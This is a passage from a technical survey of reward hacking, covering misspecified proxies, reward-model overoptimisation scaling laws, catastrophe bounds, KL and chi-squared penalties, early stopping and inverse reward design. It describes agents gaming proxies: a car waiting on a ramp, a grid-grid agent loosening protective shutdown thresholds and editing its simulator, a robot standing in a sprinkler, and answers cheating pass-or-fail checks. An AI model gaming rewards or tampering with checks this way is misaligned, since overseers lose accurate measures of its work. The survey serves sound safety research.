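A proxy can be accurate in common states and badly wrong in rare ones. This is a particular risk for reward models, whose scores for unfamiliar outputs are partly guesses. According to *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), high proxy scores usually go with real quality early in training, but this connection breaks down once the policy produces outputs unlike those the proxy was built on. Even rare errors can matter, because optimising for high scores favours outputs the proxy overrates. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025)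 reviews results on how much these errors matter. If extreme true rewards are more common than extreme errors, picking the highest proxy scores remains useful. As extreme errors become relatively more common, harder selection first stops helping and then does harm.

*AI Finds A Way* (2026) divides the cases differently, into flawed rewards and flawed environments. If an agent exploits a bug in a simulator, fixing the bug may work better than revising the reward. The boundary is fuzzy because the reward and the environment together define the task.

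### When omitted features compete for the same resources

An omitted feature often does fine by luck, since an agent with no reason to protect it also has no reason to damage it. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, study a situation in which the agent does have a reason. Their model rests on five premises:

1. A person cares about several attributes of the world, and more of any attribute is always better.
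2. The attributes share a limited resource, so beyond some point nobody can raise one without lowering another.
3. The proxy depends on only some of the attributes, and more of any of those always raises it.
4. The robot keeps improving the proxy until it reaches the maximum, or without end if there is no maximum.
5. Each attribute has a minimum below which it can't fall.

So if the robot settles in a final state, every attribute the proxy omits is at its minimum. Otherwise the robot could lower one of them a little further and use the freed resources to raise the proxy.

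Sacrificing the omitted attributes isn't necessarily bad, since the attributes in the proxy might be worth it. The main theorem gives the condition under which it must be bad. For every level of utility (the person's true reward), however low, the achievable states that reach that level must form a bounded region. The robot will then eventually push utility below any given level, provided at least one omitted attribute can fall far enough. Diminishing returns are the natural reason for this condition to hold. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define an attribute's sensitivity as the utility gained per unit of resource spent on it. Under some technical assumptions, the condition holds if each attribute's sensitivity falls toward zero as the attribute grows. The robot then keeps increasing attributes that are worth less and less by reducing ones that are worth more.

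They illustrate the model with a system that recommends content. The designer cares about advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and community well-being, and utility is the sum of the four. The squares of the four may add up to at most 100. The proxy contains only revenue and engagement. Suppose that these two start at 1 each and the others at 7 each, that no attribute can fall below zero, and that the system treats each pair equally:

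| Stage | Revenue, engagement | Diversity, well-being | Proxy | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 each | 7 each | 2 | 16 |
| Midway | 5 each | 5 each | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.1 each | 0 each | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The first half of the optimisation helps the person, but the second half leaves them worse off than at the start. The floor at zero limits the loss in this example.

One of the two remedies Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider is a robot that does not change any attribute the proxy omits, so any gain in the proxy is a real gain. This is safe but sometimes useless. In the example above, diversity and well-being already use 98 of the 100 units, so such a robot could not improve anything.

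The other remedy is to update the proxy while the robot works. In the worst case this achieves nothing, because the robot could wreck an omitted attribute for a negligible gain before anyone reacts, so the person should switch it off immediately. The remedy therefore relies on the assumption that the robot is efficient, meaning that it takes from omitted attributes only what it needs to raise the proxy. The person puts the most sensitive attributes in the proxy, lets the robot make a small improvement, then checks the sensitivities again and revises the proxy. Each round raises true utility if the rounds are short enough. In the example, sensitivity is 1 divided by twice the attribute's level. At the start it is 0.5 for revenue and engagement and 0.07 for the other two attributes, so the original proxy is the right one. When all four levels reach 5, the sensitivities are equal and the person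 should stop the robot. In this example, that is the best possible state.

In general, this method can stop short of the best state, but combining the two remedies reaches it. The proxy then contains the most sensitive attribute and the least sensitive one, the robot holds all the others fixed, and the person keeps updating the pair. The proofs also assume that utility and the resource constraint are smooth and have no awkward local optima. I think most designers would agree that the most demanding assumption is that the person knows what matters most in the current state and can change the proxy faster than the robot changes the world.

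Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, reach a related conclusion by applying mathematics from the economics of employment to an AI agent and its reward model. Holmström and Milgrom used this mathematics in 1991 to show that workers with several tasks shift their effort toward the ones their employer can measure. According to the summary in *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026), the agent must under-invest in any aspect of quality that the evaluation omits.

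### Abrupt drops in more capable agents

In these models, a stronger optimiser moves further along the same path. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) tested whether more capable agents do more harm with the same proxy. In one of their simulations, cars join a highway from a ramp. A trained policy controls the acceleration of some cars, and a standard model of human driving controls the rest. The designer wants short commutes, but the proxy rewards a high average speed.

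Policies with small neural networks let the automated cars merge, which slowed the other traffic slightly. Policies with larger networks stopped the automated cars on the ramp. Traffic on the highway no longer had to make room, so the average speed rose, but the average commute got much longer because some passengers never arrived. Suppose there are 20 cars, one of them automated. If it merges, all 20 drive at 28 metres per second. If it waits on the ramp, the other 19 drive at 30, and the average across all 20 cars is 28.5.

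Past a certain network size, the agent's behaviour suddenly changes, the proxy reward jumps and the true reward drops sharply. Pan and colleagues call this a phase transition. Of the four faulty proxies they tried in traffic simulations, three reduced the true reward, each through a phase transition. The fourth, which penalised acceleration too little, did not reduce it. Giving the agent finer control over acceleration also lowered the true reward, while the proxy reward stayed about the same.

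This is worrying for anyone who tests a small agent and then deploys a larger one, because the trend among small agents gives little warning. It is less clear how far the result generalises, since network size is only a rough measure of capability and a threshold in one traffic simulator can't be used to predict one elsewhere. Later the same year, researchers at OpenAI found that a larger policy did not exploit a reward model noticeably more than a smaller one.

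### The rise and fall of true reward

That finding comes from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022), which studied how the true reward changes as a language model optimises a proxy. Like Razin and colleagues, the researchers used another reward model in place of the true reward. This "gold" model, with 6 billion parameters, labelled 100,000 comparisons, and the researchers used 90 percent of them to train proxies with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a language model against each proxy and tracked the gold score.

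They measured the amount of optimisation by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the initial policy π₀. This is the average of log(π(y)/π₀(y)) over the answers y that the new policy π gives, and it is zero if the policy hasn't changed. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, the gain in gold reward G followed one of two formulas:

Best-of-n sampling: G(d) = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: G(d) = d(α − β log d)

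The constants α and β depend on the proxy. In both formulas, α sets the early rise and β the later fall. For best-of-n sampling, the gain peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that distance, which is four times the KL divergence. For reinforcement learning, it peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1). With made-up values of α = 1 and β = 0.2, best-of-n sampling peaks at a KL divergence of 6.25, equivalent to picking the best of about 1,400 answers.

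Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing data for up to 1,000 answers, and it still fitted when they checked it with up to 60,000. The reinforcement learning formula can't be right very close to the start, since it implies an infinite slope there. Larger proxies and more comparisons led to higher gold scores, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the proxies were barely better than chance. Gao and colleagues also compared policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters. The larger one started out better and gained less, but both peaked at almost the same KL divergence, with almost the same gap between proxy and gold scores. This doesn't contradict the traffic result, because the researchers measured the amount of optimisation separately from the size of the policy. It suggests that size alone doesn't cause the harm, though two sizes are weak evidence.

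Why does the gold score fall, rather than just level off? Suppose the proxy equals the true reward plus an independent error, and both follow a normal distribution. If you select answers with high proxy scores, the share of the proxy gain that is real is

Var(true reward) / (Var(true reward) + Var(error))

If the true reward and the proxy's error have equal variances, half of the gain in proxy reward is real. The designer gains less than the proxy indicates but is never worse off, however strong the selection. As Gao and colleagues point out, noise of this kind can't produce the fall in true reward they observed. Either extreme errors are more common than in a normal distribution, or the errors are tied to particular kinds of output that optimisation favours.

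Later work has mostly extended these curves rather than overturned them. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the reinforcement learning formula to methods that train a language model directly on preference judgements, without a separate reward model. With GPT-4's preferences as the measure of quality, the formula's typical error was half that of a quadratic curve. The problem therefore persists even without an explicit proxy.

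Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for how the curves depend on the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. If rewards are normally distributed with standard deviation σ, the best of N answers beats the average by about σ√(2 log N), and selecting it costs a KL divergence of about log N. This explains the early rise with d. But M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, so they can't help anyone find an answer better than the best of those. The achievable gain therefore grows roughly as

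√(min(log M, K))

where K is the KL divergence the designer allows. It follows that K should grow only with the logarithm of M. The rule also implies that extra data pays off slowly: ignoring constants, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the ceiling by only about 40 percent.

Aouad and colleagues tested this with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. For the smallest proxy, the square root of log M explained 99.2 percent of the variation in the peak gold reward, compared with 80.3 percent for the square root of M. But plain log M explained 99.0 percent, and did slightly better with noisy labels, so neither log M nor its square root is clearly better for that proxy. The larger proxies favoured the square root of log M more clearly. The theory explains why the true reward rises and has a ceiling, but not why it falls. Its ideal proxy scores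 each answer at its expected true reward given the data, and optimising such a proxy can't lower the true reward on average.

### When a fixed proxy leads to catastrophe

Most of the failures described so far are easy to fix once someone notices them. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) ask when a wrong proxy would lead to something much worse. They study consequentialist proxies, which reward the agent based only on the outcome, not on how the agent brought it about. The designer fixes the proxy in advance. The agent then learns exactly how its environment works and chooses the policy with the highest expected proxy reward.

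Marklund and colleagues define catastrophe using two levels of true reward. The contemporary value is the best true reward available to uninformed policies. For example, a robot running a random, untrained network will probably fall over and lie there, which is useless but harmless. The primordial value is the best true reward available from maximising a random reward function. A superintelligent robot that did this would rearrange the world into something people would probably find worthless. Marklund and colleagues assume that the primordial value is near zero and the contemporary value well above it. They set a safety threshold between the two and count anything below it as catastrophic.

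The main theorem gives the least information about the true reward that a proxy must contain if the agent is to stay above the threshold. Let v be the threshold and u the primordial value plus half its standard deviation. Let a be the attainability of the most attainable outcome, meaning the probability, averaged over possible environments, that a capable agent could bring that outcome about if it tried. Then

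bits needed ≥ (1/a) × [v log₂(v/u) + (1 − v) log₂((1 − v)/(1 − u))]

The bracket grows as safe outcomes get rarer, because the designer needs more bits to specify one. The factor 1/a is there because the specified outcome may turn out to be unattainable, so the proxy has to list many alternatives. If each has a one-in-a-million chance of being attainable, the list needs about a million entries.

If v is 0.5, u is 0.01 and a is one in a million, the bound is about 2.3 million bits, or 0.3 megabytes, which a designer could easily supply. Marklund and colleagues suggest that, for an agent that maintains a company's software, specifying one outcome might take terabytes and the list might need millions or billions of outcomes. But for the bracket to reach even one terabyte, u would have to be extremely close to zero, with almost every outcome worth almost exactly nothing. The argument therefore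 depends heavily on how rare acceptable outcomes are, which nobody has measured.

The theorem also assumes that the true rewards of different outcomes are independent, so the agent learns nothing about one outcome from another. Real preferences aren't independent in this way. A second theorem covers an agent that generalises perfectly within groups of similar outcomes but not between them. Marklund and colleagues argue that this may not help much, because if one outcome in a group is out of reach, similar ones probably are too. This seems right for narrow groups. But if a broad, recognisable group of safe outcomes, such as those in which the agent switches itself off, were nearly always attainable, then a would be close to 1 and the list of alternatives would hardly be needed.

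The theorem also assumes that what people value is unrelated to what is attainable. The two could be positively or negatively related, and the theorem doesn't cover either case.

The gap between contemporary and primordial value explains much of the catastrophe in Marklund and colleagues' model, as a comparison with Aouad and colleagues shows. Aouad and colleagues also model an agent choosing among outcomes with limited information, but in their model a randomly chosen answer is as good, on average, as one from the initial policy. Optimising a worthless proxy therefore does no harm, and at worst the true reward levels off. In Marklund and colleagues' model, most of what a powerful optimiser could aim for is far worse than leaving things alone. Aouad and colleagues' model seems closer to the truth for a chatbot choosing between paragraphs, but Marklund and colleagues' may be closer for an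 agent running an electricity grid. In the latter's example, such an agent is rewarded for having few outages and passing simulated safety tests, so it loosens the thresholds that trigger protective shutdowns and edits the simulator. A designer could forbid both tricks after seeing them, but can't list every such trick in advance.

The conclusion also fails if the agent doesn't fully maximise the proxy. Marklund and colleagues prove that if some of the best uninformed policies are better than others, then however few bits the designer supplies, some proxy combined with a suitably weak optimiser does better than the contemporary value. This result, which they call Goldilocks' Law, shows that a right amount of optimisation exists, but not how to find it or how much it would gain.

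The theorem also doesn't apply when a designer keeps revising the proxy as the agent acts, which is the remedy Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell analysed, or when an agent is trained to imitate people's actions rather than to achieve outcomes. Nor does it cover many current systems, because developers usually stop training early and then deploy them with frozen parameters, so they aren't explicitly maximising anything when people use them. They might still behave as if they were, and Marklund and colleagues leave open when that would be dangerous.

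## Limiting optimisation with a trusted policy

A designer can check a proxy only on behaviour they have seen or imagined. For example, average speed predicts commute times well only while cars drive as people usually do. This suggests keeping the agent close to a reference policy whose behaviour the designer knows, such as a model of human driving or the language model from before reward training. The proxy then has to be accurate only for modest changes to that behaviour.

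### The KL penalty

The most common way to keep the agent close is to subtract a penalty from the proxy return, so that training maximises

J′(π) − β × KL(π‖π₀)

The KL divergence, which Gao and colleagues used to measure the amount of optimisation, shows on a logarithmic scale how much more likely the new policy's answers are than they were under the reference policy π₀. Suppose the new policy gives only the better half of the reference policy's answers, in the same proportions as before. Each is now twice as likely, so the divergence is log 2, or about 0.7. If it gives only the best tenth, the divergence is about 2.3. The number β sets how much proxy reward the agent must gain to justify each unit of divergence. When an agent takes many actions in a row, designers usually compare the two policies' action probabilities in each state and average over the states the new policy visits.

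The policy that maximises this objective multiplies each answer's original probability by exp(R′(y)/β) and rescales the results to sum to one. If two answers have the same proxy reward, the ratio of their probabilities therefore stays the same. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) applies this to automatic pass-or-fail checks. If a tenth of the reference model's passing answers cheat the check, a tenth of the passing answers still cheat after training, whatever the value of β. When the pass rate rises from 20 to 90 percent, the share of all answers that cheat therefore rises from 2 to 9 percent. This holds for the exact optimum on a single prompt. In a real network, training on one prompt also changes the answers to others, which can reduce or increase cheating.

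### A guarantee based on correlation

The KL penalty is a rule of thumb, and the designer can't tell from it how much true reward to expect. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan's *Correlated Proxies* derives a guarantee from a definition of reward hacking. It calls R′ an r-correlated proxy if its correlation with the true reward R is r > 0 over the states and actions that the reference policy visits. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for such a proxy earns less true reward than the reference policy.

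The two rewards may differ by any amount in states the reference policy doesn't visit. Suppose the robot in the yard has a reference policy that crosses the grass 90 percent of the time, takes the dirt detour 10 percent of the time and never enters the lava. The proxy is right about grass and dirt, so it correlates perfectly with the true reward under this policy, even though it is wrong about lava by 100 points. Maximising the proxy without limits is still reward hacking, because the robot walks into the lava. The definition excludes proxies that were bad from the start. An agent trained on −R, the negative of the true reward, would do terribly, but this doesn't count as reward hacking because −R correlates negatively with R.

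The guarantee uses a different measure of distance. Let μ(s, a) be the share of its time that the new policy spends taking action a in state s, counting later steps for less, and let μ₀(s, a) be the same share for the reference policy. The χ² (chi-squared) divergence is

χ² = sum over all s and a of (μ(s, a) − μ₀(s, a))² / μ₀(s, a)

If a policy keeps only half of the reference policy's behaviour, measured by probability, and keeps it in the same proportions, its χ² is 1. If it keeps only a fifth, χ² is 4. If it does anything the reference policy never does, χ² is infinite.

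The derivation takes three steps:

1. Rescale both rewards to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 under the reference policy, and call them Z (true) and Z′ (proxy). The average of Z × Z′ is then r.
2. Let D = Z′ − rZ, the part of the proxy that the true reward doesn't account for. Under the reference policy, D has mean 0 and variance 1 + r² − 2r² = 1 − r².
3. Under the new policy, the average of D is the sum of (μ − μ₀) × D. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this is at most √(1 − r²) × √χ².

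The average of D under the new policy is also the proxy gain minus r times the true gain. Rearranging gives

true gain ≥ (proxy gain − √((1 − r²)χ²)) / r

Each gain is an improvement over the reference policy, measured in standard deviations of the proxy or true reward respectively. If r is 0.8, then √(1 − r²) is 0.6. A proxy gain of 1 at a χ² of 1 guarantees a true gain of at least (1 − 0.6)/0.8 = 0.5. At a χ² of 4, the same proxy gain gives a lower bound of (1 − 1.2)/0.8 = −0.25, so the true reward may have fallen.

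A worse proxy gives a weaker guarantee, even though the formula divides by r, because the proxy gain can't exceed √χ². At a χ² of 1, the largest possible guarantee is 0.5 when r is 0.8 and 0.15 when r is 0.3. Laidlaw and colleagues also show that in some environments no policy has a positive guarantee, even though a better policy exists. In that case, the designer can still keep the reference policy.

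Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, worked out the worst case exactly. Among all true rewards with correlation r to the proxy, the lowest true gain is

r × proxy gain − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − proxy gain²)

This gives 0.8 instead of 0.5 in the first example, and −0.24 in the second. Both formulas cross zero when the proxy gain equals √((1 − r²)χ²), so the newer one gives a larger gain, but only where the older one also gives a gain.

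### Penalties on actions and on visits

The KL penalty usually compares the policies' action probabilities, while the guarantee relies on comparing how often they visit each state and take each action there. The difference matters when small changes add up. In a simulation of diabetes treatment, an agent gave slightly less insulin at each step than the reference policy. The action probabilities were close, but the patient's glucose drifted far outside the healthy range. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that, in general, almost no penalty on actions alone can guarantee a gain in true reward.

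They tested both kinds of penalty in four simulations with faulty proxies. In the traffic simulation, the proxy rewarded average speed. In the pandemic simulation, the agent set the level of lockdown, and the proxy did not count the political damage. In the glucose simulation, the proxy gave the cost of insulin more weight than the patient's health. In a small grid world, a robot watered tomatoes but could also earn proxy reward by standing in a sprinkler, which made all the tomatoes look watered. The table gives the median true reward over five runs (higher is better).

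| Training | Traffic (thousands) | Pandemic | Glucose (thousands) | Tomatoes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy, no penalty | −57.4 | −29.6 | −599 | 2.4 |
| Reference policy | −2.28 | −12.3 | −72.6 | 5.9 |
| KL on actions | −1.33 | −12.2 | −73.4 | 6.3 |
| χ² on actions | −1.29 | −12.3 | −74.8 | 6.2 |
| KL on visits | −1.25 | −11.7 | −48.9 | 6.9 |
| χ² on visits | −1.15 | −11.2 | −47.6 | 9.2 |
| True reward | −0.93 | −2.7 | −43.4 | 8.5 |

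Every penalty prevented the disasters in the first row. Penalties on visits improved on the reference policy in all four simulations, but penalties on actions gave essentially no improvement in the pandemic and glucose simulations. A penalty that compared only states, not the actions taken in them, did even better in the pandemic simulation. In the traffic simulation, however, the χ² version of this penalty barely beat the reference policy.

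These are best-case results, because the researchers used the true reward to choose the strength of each penalty. A designer who can't do that needs an estimate of r. Liu and colleagues chose r without the true reward, by taking the value whose trained policy had the best worst-case return. They also found that the original method often underestimated how far a policy had strayed from the reference policy. That method trains a second network to tell the two policies' behaviour apart, and the network had received too few updates. As a result, some policies still went where the reference policy never did, though more updates reduced this problem. Liu and colleagues' own method had the best worst-case returns, as expected, since it maximises them, and its true rewards were competitive with those of the original method.

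For a chatbot that gives one answer to one prompt, penalising actions is the same as penalising visits, so the only remaining choice is between KL and χ². Laidlaw and colleagues used a large reward model in place of the true reward and measured a reward of 16.4 for the reference policy, 16.8 with a KL penalty, 16.9 with a χ² penalty and 9.2 with no penalty. The difference between the two penalties is smaller than the variation between runs with KL. Penalties on visits should matter more for language models that hold long conversations or use tools.

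### Heavy-tailed errors

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) gives a stronger reason to prefer χ². In the paper's model, the proxy reward is the true reward plus an error. If the error is heavy-tailed, meaning that the chance it exceeds t shrinks more slowly than any exponential in t, then some policies with almost no KL divergence from the reference policy have an enormous proxy reward but are no better than the reference policy.

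Such a policy copies the reference policy nearly all the time and very occasionally gives an answer with a huge error. For example, suppose the chance of an error above t is 1/t³. Let the new policy give such an answer with probability 10/t, which raises the average proxy reward by about 10 or more. The KL cost is roughly

(10/t) × log((10/t) / (1/t³))

At t = 1,000, the policy gives an extreme answer 1 percent of the time and the divergence is about 0.15. At t = 100,000, it does so 0.01 percent of the time and the divergence is about 0.002. The divergence falls because the logarithm grows much more slowly than 10/t shrinks. If the chance of an error above t were e^(−t) instead, the logarithm would grow about as fast as t, and the divergence would stay near 10.

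If the true reward is light-tailed, it hardly changes, because nearly all the answers are the same as before. So in this "catastrophe" the proxy score no longer reflects the true reward, but the policy need not be any worse than the reference.

Kwa and colleagues also proved that if the error is light-tailed and independent of the true reward, and the true reward has no upper limit, loosening the KL penalty can raise the true reward as far as you like. But independence is a strong condition. In one of their examples, the proxy is exact for very good and very bad answers, while its scores for ordinary answers are noisy but right on average. Nearly all the highest scores go to ordinary answers that the proxy happens to overrate, so selecting for high scores no longer helps.

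It is unclear how often real errors are heavy-tailed. Kwa and colleagues found that scores from two open reward models mostly followed a roughly normal distribution, though one test was ambiguous. They also searched for token sequences that one of the models would overrate. Using the most overrated sequence they found 1 percent of the time would have raised the average score by only about 0.02, at a KL divergence of 13. A stronger search might find sequences that the model overrates more. Designers can rule out this failure by capping the reward, but a cap causes problems where extreme outcomes matter. For example, a trading agent has no reason to prefer a large loss to a ruinous one if the cap gives both the same reward.

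The tail argument is much weaker against a χ² penalty. In the example above, χ² is about 100,000 at t = 1,000 and 10 million at t = 100,000, so the penalty grows as the policy becomes more extreme. *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (2026) shows more generally that if the reference policy takes an action with a small probability δ, a fixed χ² budget lets the optimised policy raise that probability to the order of √δ, while a fixed KL budget lets it reach the order of 1/log(1/δ). With a budget of 1, a one-in-a-million action can become a one-in-a-thousand action under χ², but nearly a one-in-ten action under KL.

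*Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves that a family of penalties that includes log(1 + χ²) caps the proxy reward for many heavy-tailed distributions. The theorem doesn't cover errors with tails as heavy as 1/t³, but the Cauchy–Schwarz argument does, since it needs only a finite variance. To establish a gain in true reward as well as a cap on the proxy, the designer still needs r. Heavy tails make r hard to estimate, because a sample of a thousand answers will probably contain none of the one-in-a-million errors that an optimiser could find.

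### Checking the proxy where the optimiser looks

Bakshi and Bose (2026), in *Goodhart in the Planner*, measured how misleading an ordinary accuracy check can be. Their simulated robots had a reference policy that imitated recorded behaviour. At each step, a planner made 256 noisy variations on that policy's plan, scored them with a reward model learned from preference judgements, and averaged them, giving more weight to those with higher scores. Favouring high scores more sharply makes the planner optimise the learned reward more strongly.

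In one task, a robot had to open a drawer. A reward model trained on 300 human comparisons agreed with 97 percent of held-out comparisons, the highest accuracy of any the researchers trained. The reference policy opened the drawer in 10 of 10 runs, but hard search opened it in 0 of 20. The failure seems to come from 55 pairs that the person couldn't tell apart. When the researchers ordered every pair by the true reward, including those 55, hard search opened the drawer in 6 of 10 runs. The planner's variations are all similar, so it depends on the close comparisons that people skip.

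The correlation between proxy and true reward over the planner's own variations did predict the effect of gentle search. This correlation had little to do with the proxy's accuracy. One drawer model was 88 percent accurate on held-out pairs but had a correlation of 0.07 on the variations. Bakshi and Bose therefore had an evaluator rank 100 pairs of variations, estimated the correlation from those rankings and set the strength of the search with a χ² rule. When the evaluator used the true reward, this was the safest method they tried. On two tasks where hard search often failed, it succeeded in every run but kept only 86 to 94 percent of the reference policy's return, so the designer would have done better not to search at all.

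People's rankings worked less reliably. When the person whose comparisons had trained the reward model also ranked the 100 pairs, the robot opened the drawer in only 5 of 10 runs, compared with 10 of 10 when a second person ranked them. If the rankings repeat a mistake that the reward model learned, the two appear to agree. Correcting for the many ties also raised the first person's result to 10 of 10.

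The experiments also suggest that the choice of divergence has limited benefit. KL and χ² weights led to similar true returns at the same distance from the reference, and χ² helped mainly by moving the plan less.

### Stopping early

A designer can start from a safe policy and stop training before the true reward falls, instead of adding a penalty. In Gao and colleagues' curves, that would mean stopping at the true reward's peak, which the designer can't see. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) gives a stopping rule that doesn't require measuring the true reward.

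As in the work of Skalse and colleagues, each policy is a point in the space of visit counts. Training first moves the point in the direction that raises the proxy fastest. If this direction is less than 90 degrees from the one that raises the true reward fastest, the true reward rises too. Visit counts can't fall below zero, so the point eventually reaches a boundary. It then moves along the boundary in whichever direction still raises the proxy, and this may lower the true reward.

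If the designer knows that the angle is at most θ, the rule is to stop training when the proxy gain per unit of distance falls below sin θ times the steepest possible rate. Up to that point, every true reward within the angle is still rising. If θ is 37 degrees, sin θ is 0.6, so training stops when the proxy climbs at less than 60 percent of its steepest rate. The correlation guarantee has the same structure, with r in place of cos θ, so an r of 0.8 also gave 0.6. Unlike the guarantee, the stopping rule applies the test to each step rather than to the whole move away from the reference policy.

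Karwowski and colleagues tested this rule on small random environments, including grids and trees. Without the rule, the true reward rose and then fell in 19.3 percent of the experiments. With it, the true reward never fell, but stopping early lost between 10 and 44 percent of the reward on average, depending on the environment. The loss was smaller when θ was small. If the designer's limit on θ is too low, the protection can fail completely. The method also needs visit counts, which are hard to estimate in large environments.

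A simpler approach is to monitor a separate measure of quality. *EvalStop* (2026) stops training a language model when the model's scores on other evaluations indicate that it is exploiting the reward model. In a simulation with both healthy and reward-hacking runs, 98 percent of its detections were correct, and it wrongly flagged 1.5 percent of the healthy runs. It has not been tested on records of real training runs, and it would miss a model that learned to exploit the evaluations too.

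### The cost of staying close

The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits the true reward in the same way as the proxy. At a χ² of 1, the true reward can't rise by more than one standard deviation, however good the proxy is. This limit matters little when the reference policy is nearly optimal, but a lot when it is poor. In the pandemic simulation, the best penalised policy scored −10.2, compared with −12.3 for the reference and −2.7 for an agent trained on the true reward. A penalised policy also can't make any improvement that requires something the reference policy never does.

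Similar drawbacks appear in other settings. *iADD* (2026) reports that a KL penalty made an image generator less prone to reward hacking, but the generator did worse than with the paper's own method, which has no such penalty. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) studied training in several rounds, with a new reward model for each. Restarting every round from the original language model was the most robust choice, but it gave the model less room to improve.

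Loosening the penalty lets the agent improve further, but also lets it exploit the proxy's errors again. For this reason, *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) argues for correcting the proxy itself, so that the agent can safely move further from its reference policy.

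## Inferring the intended reward from the written one

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues developed inverse reward design, a method for inferring the reward that a proxy's designer intended. It assumes that designers tend to write proxies that lead to truly good behaviour in the training environment. The agent works out how it would have behaved there under the proxy, and then which true rewards would make that behaviour good.

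Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare this to the way people interpret sentences. Someone who hears that some of the apples are red usually concludes that not all of them are, because a speaker who meant all of them would have said so. An agent can similarly learn about the intended reward from the proxies that the designer could have written but didn't.

### From the proxy to a posterior

Let V(R′, R) be the average return that an agent trained on the proxy R′ would earn in the training environment, if R were the true reward. The designer model is the noisily rational chooser described earlier, applied to proxies:

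P(R′ | R) = exp(β·V(R′, R)) / Z(R)

Z(R) is the normalising constant, which makes the probabilities sum to one. It is the sum of exp(β·V(R″, R)) over every proxy R″ the designer could have written. The parameter β now measures the designer's skill at writing rewards.

The numbers in the proxy matter only through the behaviour they produce in training. If the robot would have taken the same routes in training whether reaching a target earned 10 points or 1,000, the two values give the same evidence about the intended reward.

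Bayes' rule then gives the posterior, the agent's updated belief about the true reward:

P(R | R′) ∝ P(R) × exp(β·V(R′, R)) / Z(R)

Suppose the training yard has two routes to the target, one over four cells of dirt and one over two cells of grass. Dirt costs 1 per cell, so the dirt route costs 4. The robot doesn't know whether grass costs 3 per cell, which makes the grass route cost 6, or only 1, which makes it cost 2. It starts with even odds. The designer could have written two proxies, one that sends the robot over the dirt and one that sends it over the grass, and wrote the first. With β = 1, the calculation is:

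| True cost of grass | exp(−cost), dirt route | exp(−cost), grass route | Z(R) | Probability of the dirt proxy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 per cell | 0.018 | 0.002 | 0.021 | 0.88 |
| 1 per cell | 0.018 | 0.135 | 0.154 | 0.12 |

With even priors, the posterior is 0.88 for costly grass and 0.12 for cheap grass.

The dirt route has a penalty of 4 under both candidates, so the numerators are equal and the whole update comes from Z(R). If the penalty for grass is small, a designer who wrote the dirt proxy passed up a much better result, which makes that proxy less likely. An agent that left out Z(R) would still consider the two candidates equally likely. Bayes' rule also has a second sum, over all the candidate true rewards, but it is the same for every candidate and doesn't affect their relative probabilities.

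The answer also depends on which proxies the designer could have written. If nine of ten possible proxies send the robot over the dirt, the posterior probability that grass is costly is only 0.64, because even a designer who preferred the grass route could easily have written one of those nine. If nine of the ten send the robot over the grass, the posterior is 0.97.

A proxy written for a yard without lava leaves the robot's beliefs about lava unchanged, because the formula multiplies the lava weight by zero in every V(R″, R). The weight therefore affects neither the numerator nor Z(R). Marklund and colleagues make a similar assumption in their model of catastrophe, where the proxy depends on the true reward but contains no further information about the environment the agent will face.

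### Approximating the normalising constant

Z(R) is a sum with one term for each possible proxy, and for each term the agent must solve a planning problem to find how that proxy would have made it behave. With ten features and five possible values for each weight, there are nearly ten million proxies. If the weights can take any value, the sum becomes an integral over infinitely many proxies.

In one of their two proposed approximations, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues draw a manageable number of proxies at random, plan with each, and sum over those. They found that including the candidate R itself in the sample helped. This makes sense because an agent trained on R would score about as high as possible under R, and the largest terms dominate the sum.

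The other approximation replaces the sum over proxies with a sum over trajectories:

Z(R) ≈ (sum of exp(R(τ)) over all trajectories τ)^β

The designer model then becomes

(exp(V(R′, R)) / sum of exp(R(τ)))^β

The part inside the outer brackets is the standard formula for the probability that a noisily rational expert would demonstrate behaviour like this. Raising it to the power β gives the probability of β such demonstrations. The agent can therefore train on the proxy in the training environment, record how much of each feature it collects on average, and treat those averages as if they came from β expert demonstrations. It then runs inverse reinforcement learning, the usual method for inferring a reward from demonstrations. The better the designer is at writing rewards, the more demonstrations the agent assumes. In the yard, assuming three demonstrations of the dirt route would raise the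 probability that the intended reward penalises grass from 0.88 to 0.998.

With one proxy for each route, this approximation gives the same posterior in the yard as the full calculation. With ten proxies it still gives 0.88, rather than 0.64 or 0.97, because it counts the possible routes and ignores how many proxies lead to each. This may not matter much, since it is rarely clear which proxies a designer would have considered.

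### Planning for the worst case

The posterior alone doesn't determine what the robot should do. Suppose the robot is now in a yard where it can either cross a patch of lava or detour over four cells of dirt. The posterior gives equal probability to −10, 0 and +10 as the value of crossing the lava.

| Route | Lava is −10 | Lava is 0 | Lava is +10 | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
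| Cross the lava | −10 | 0 | 10 | 0 | −10 |
| Take the detour | −4 | −4 | −4 | −4 | −4 |

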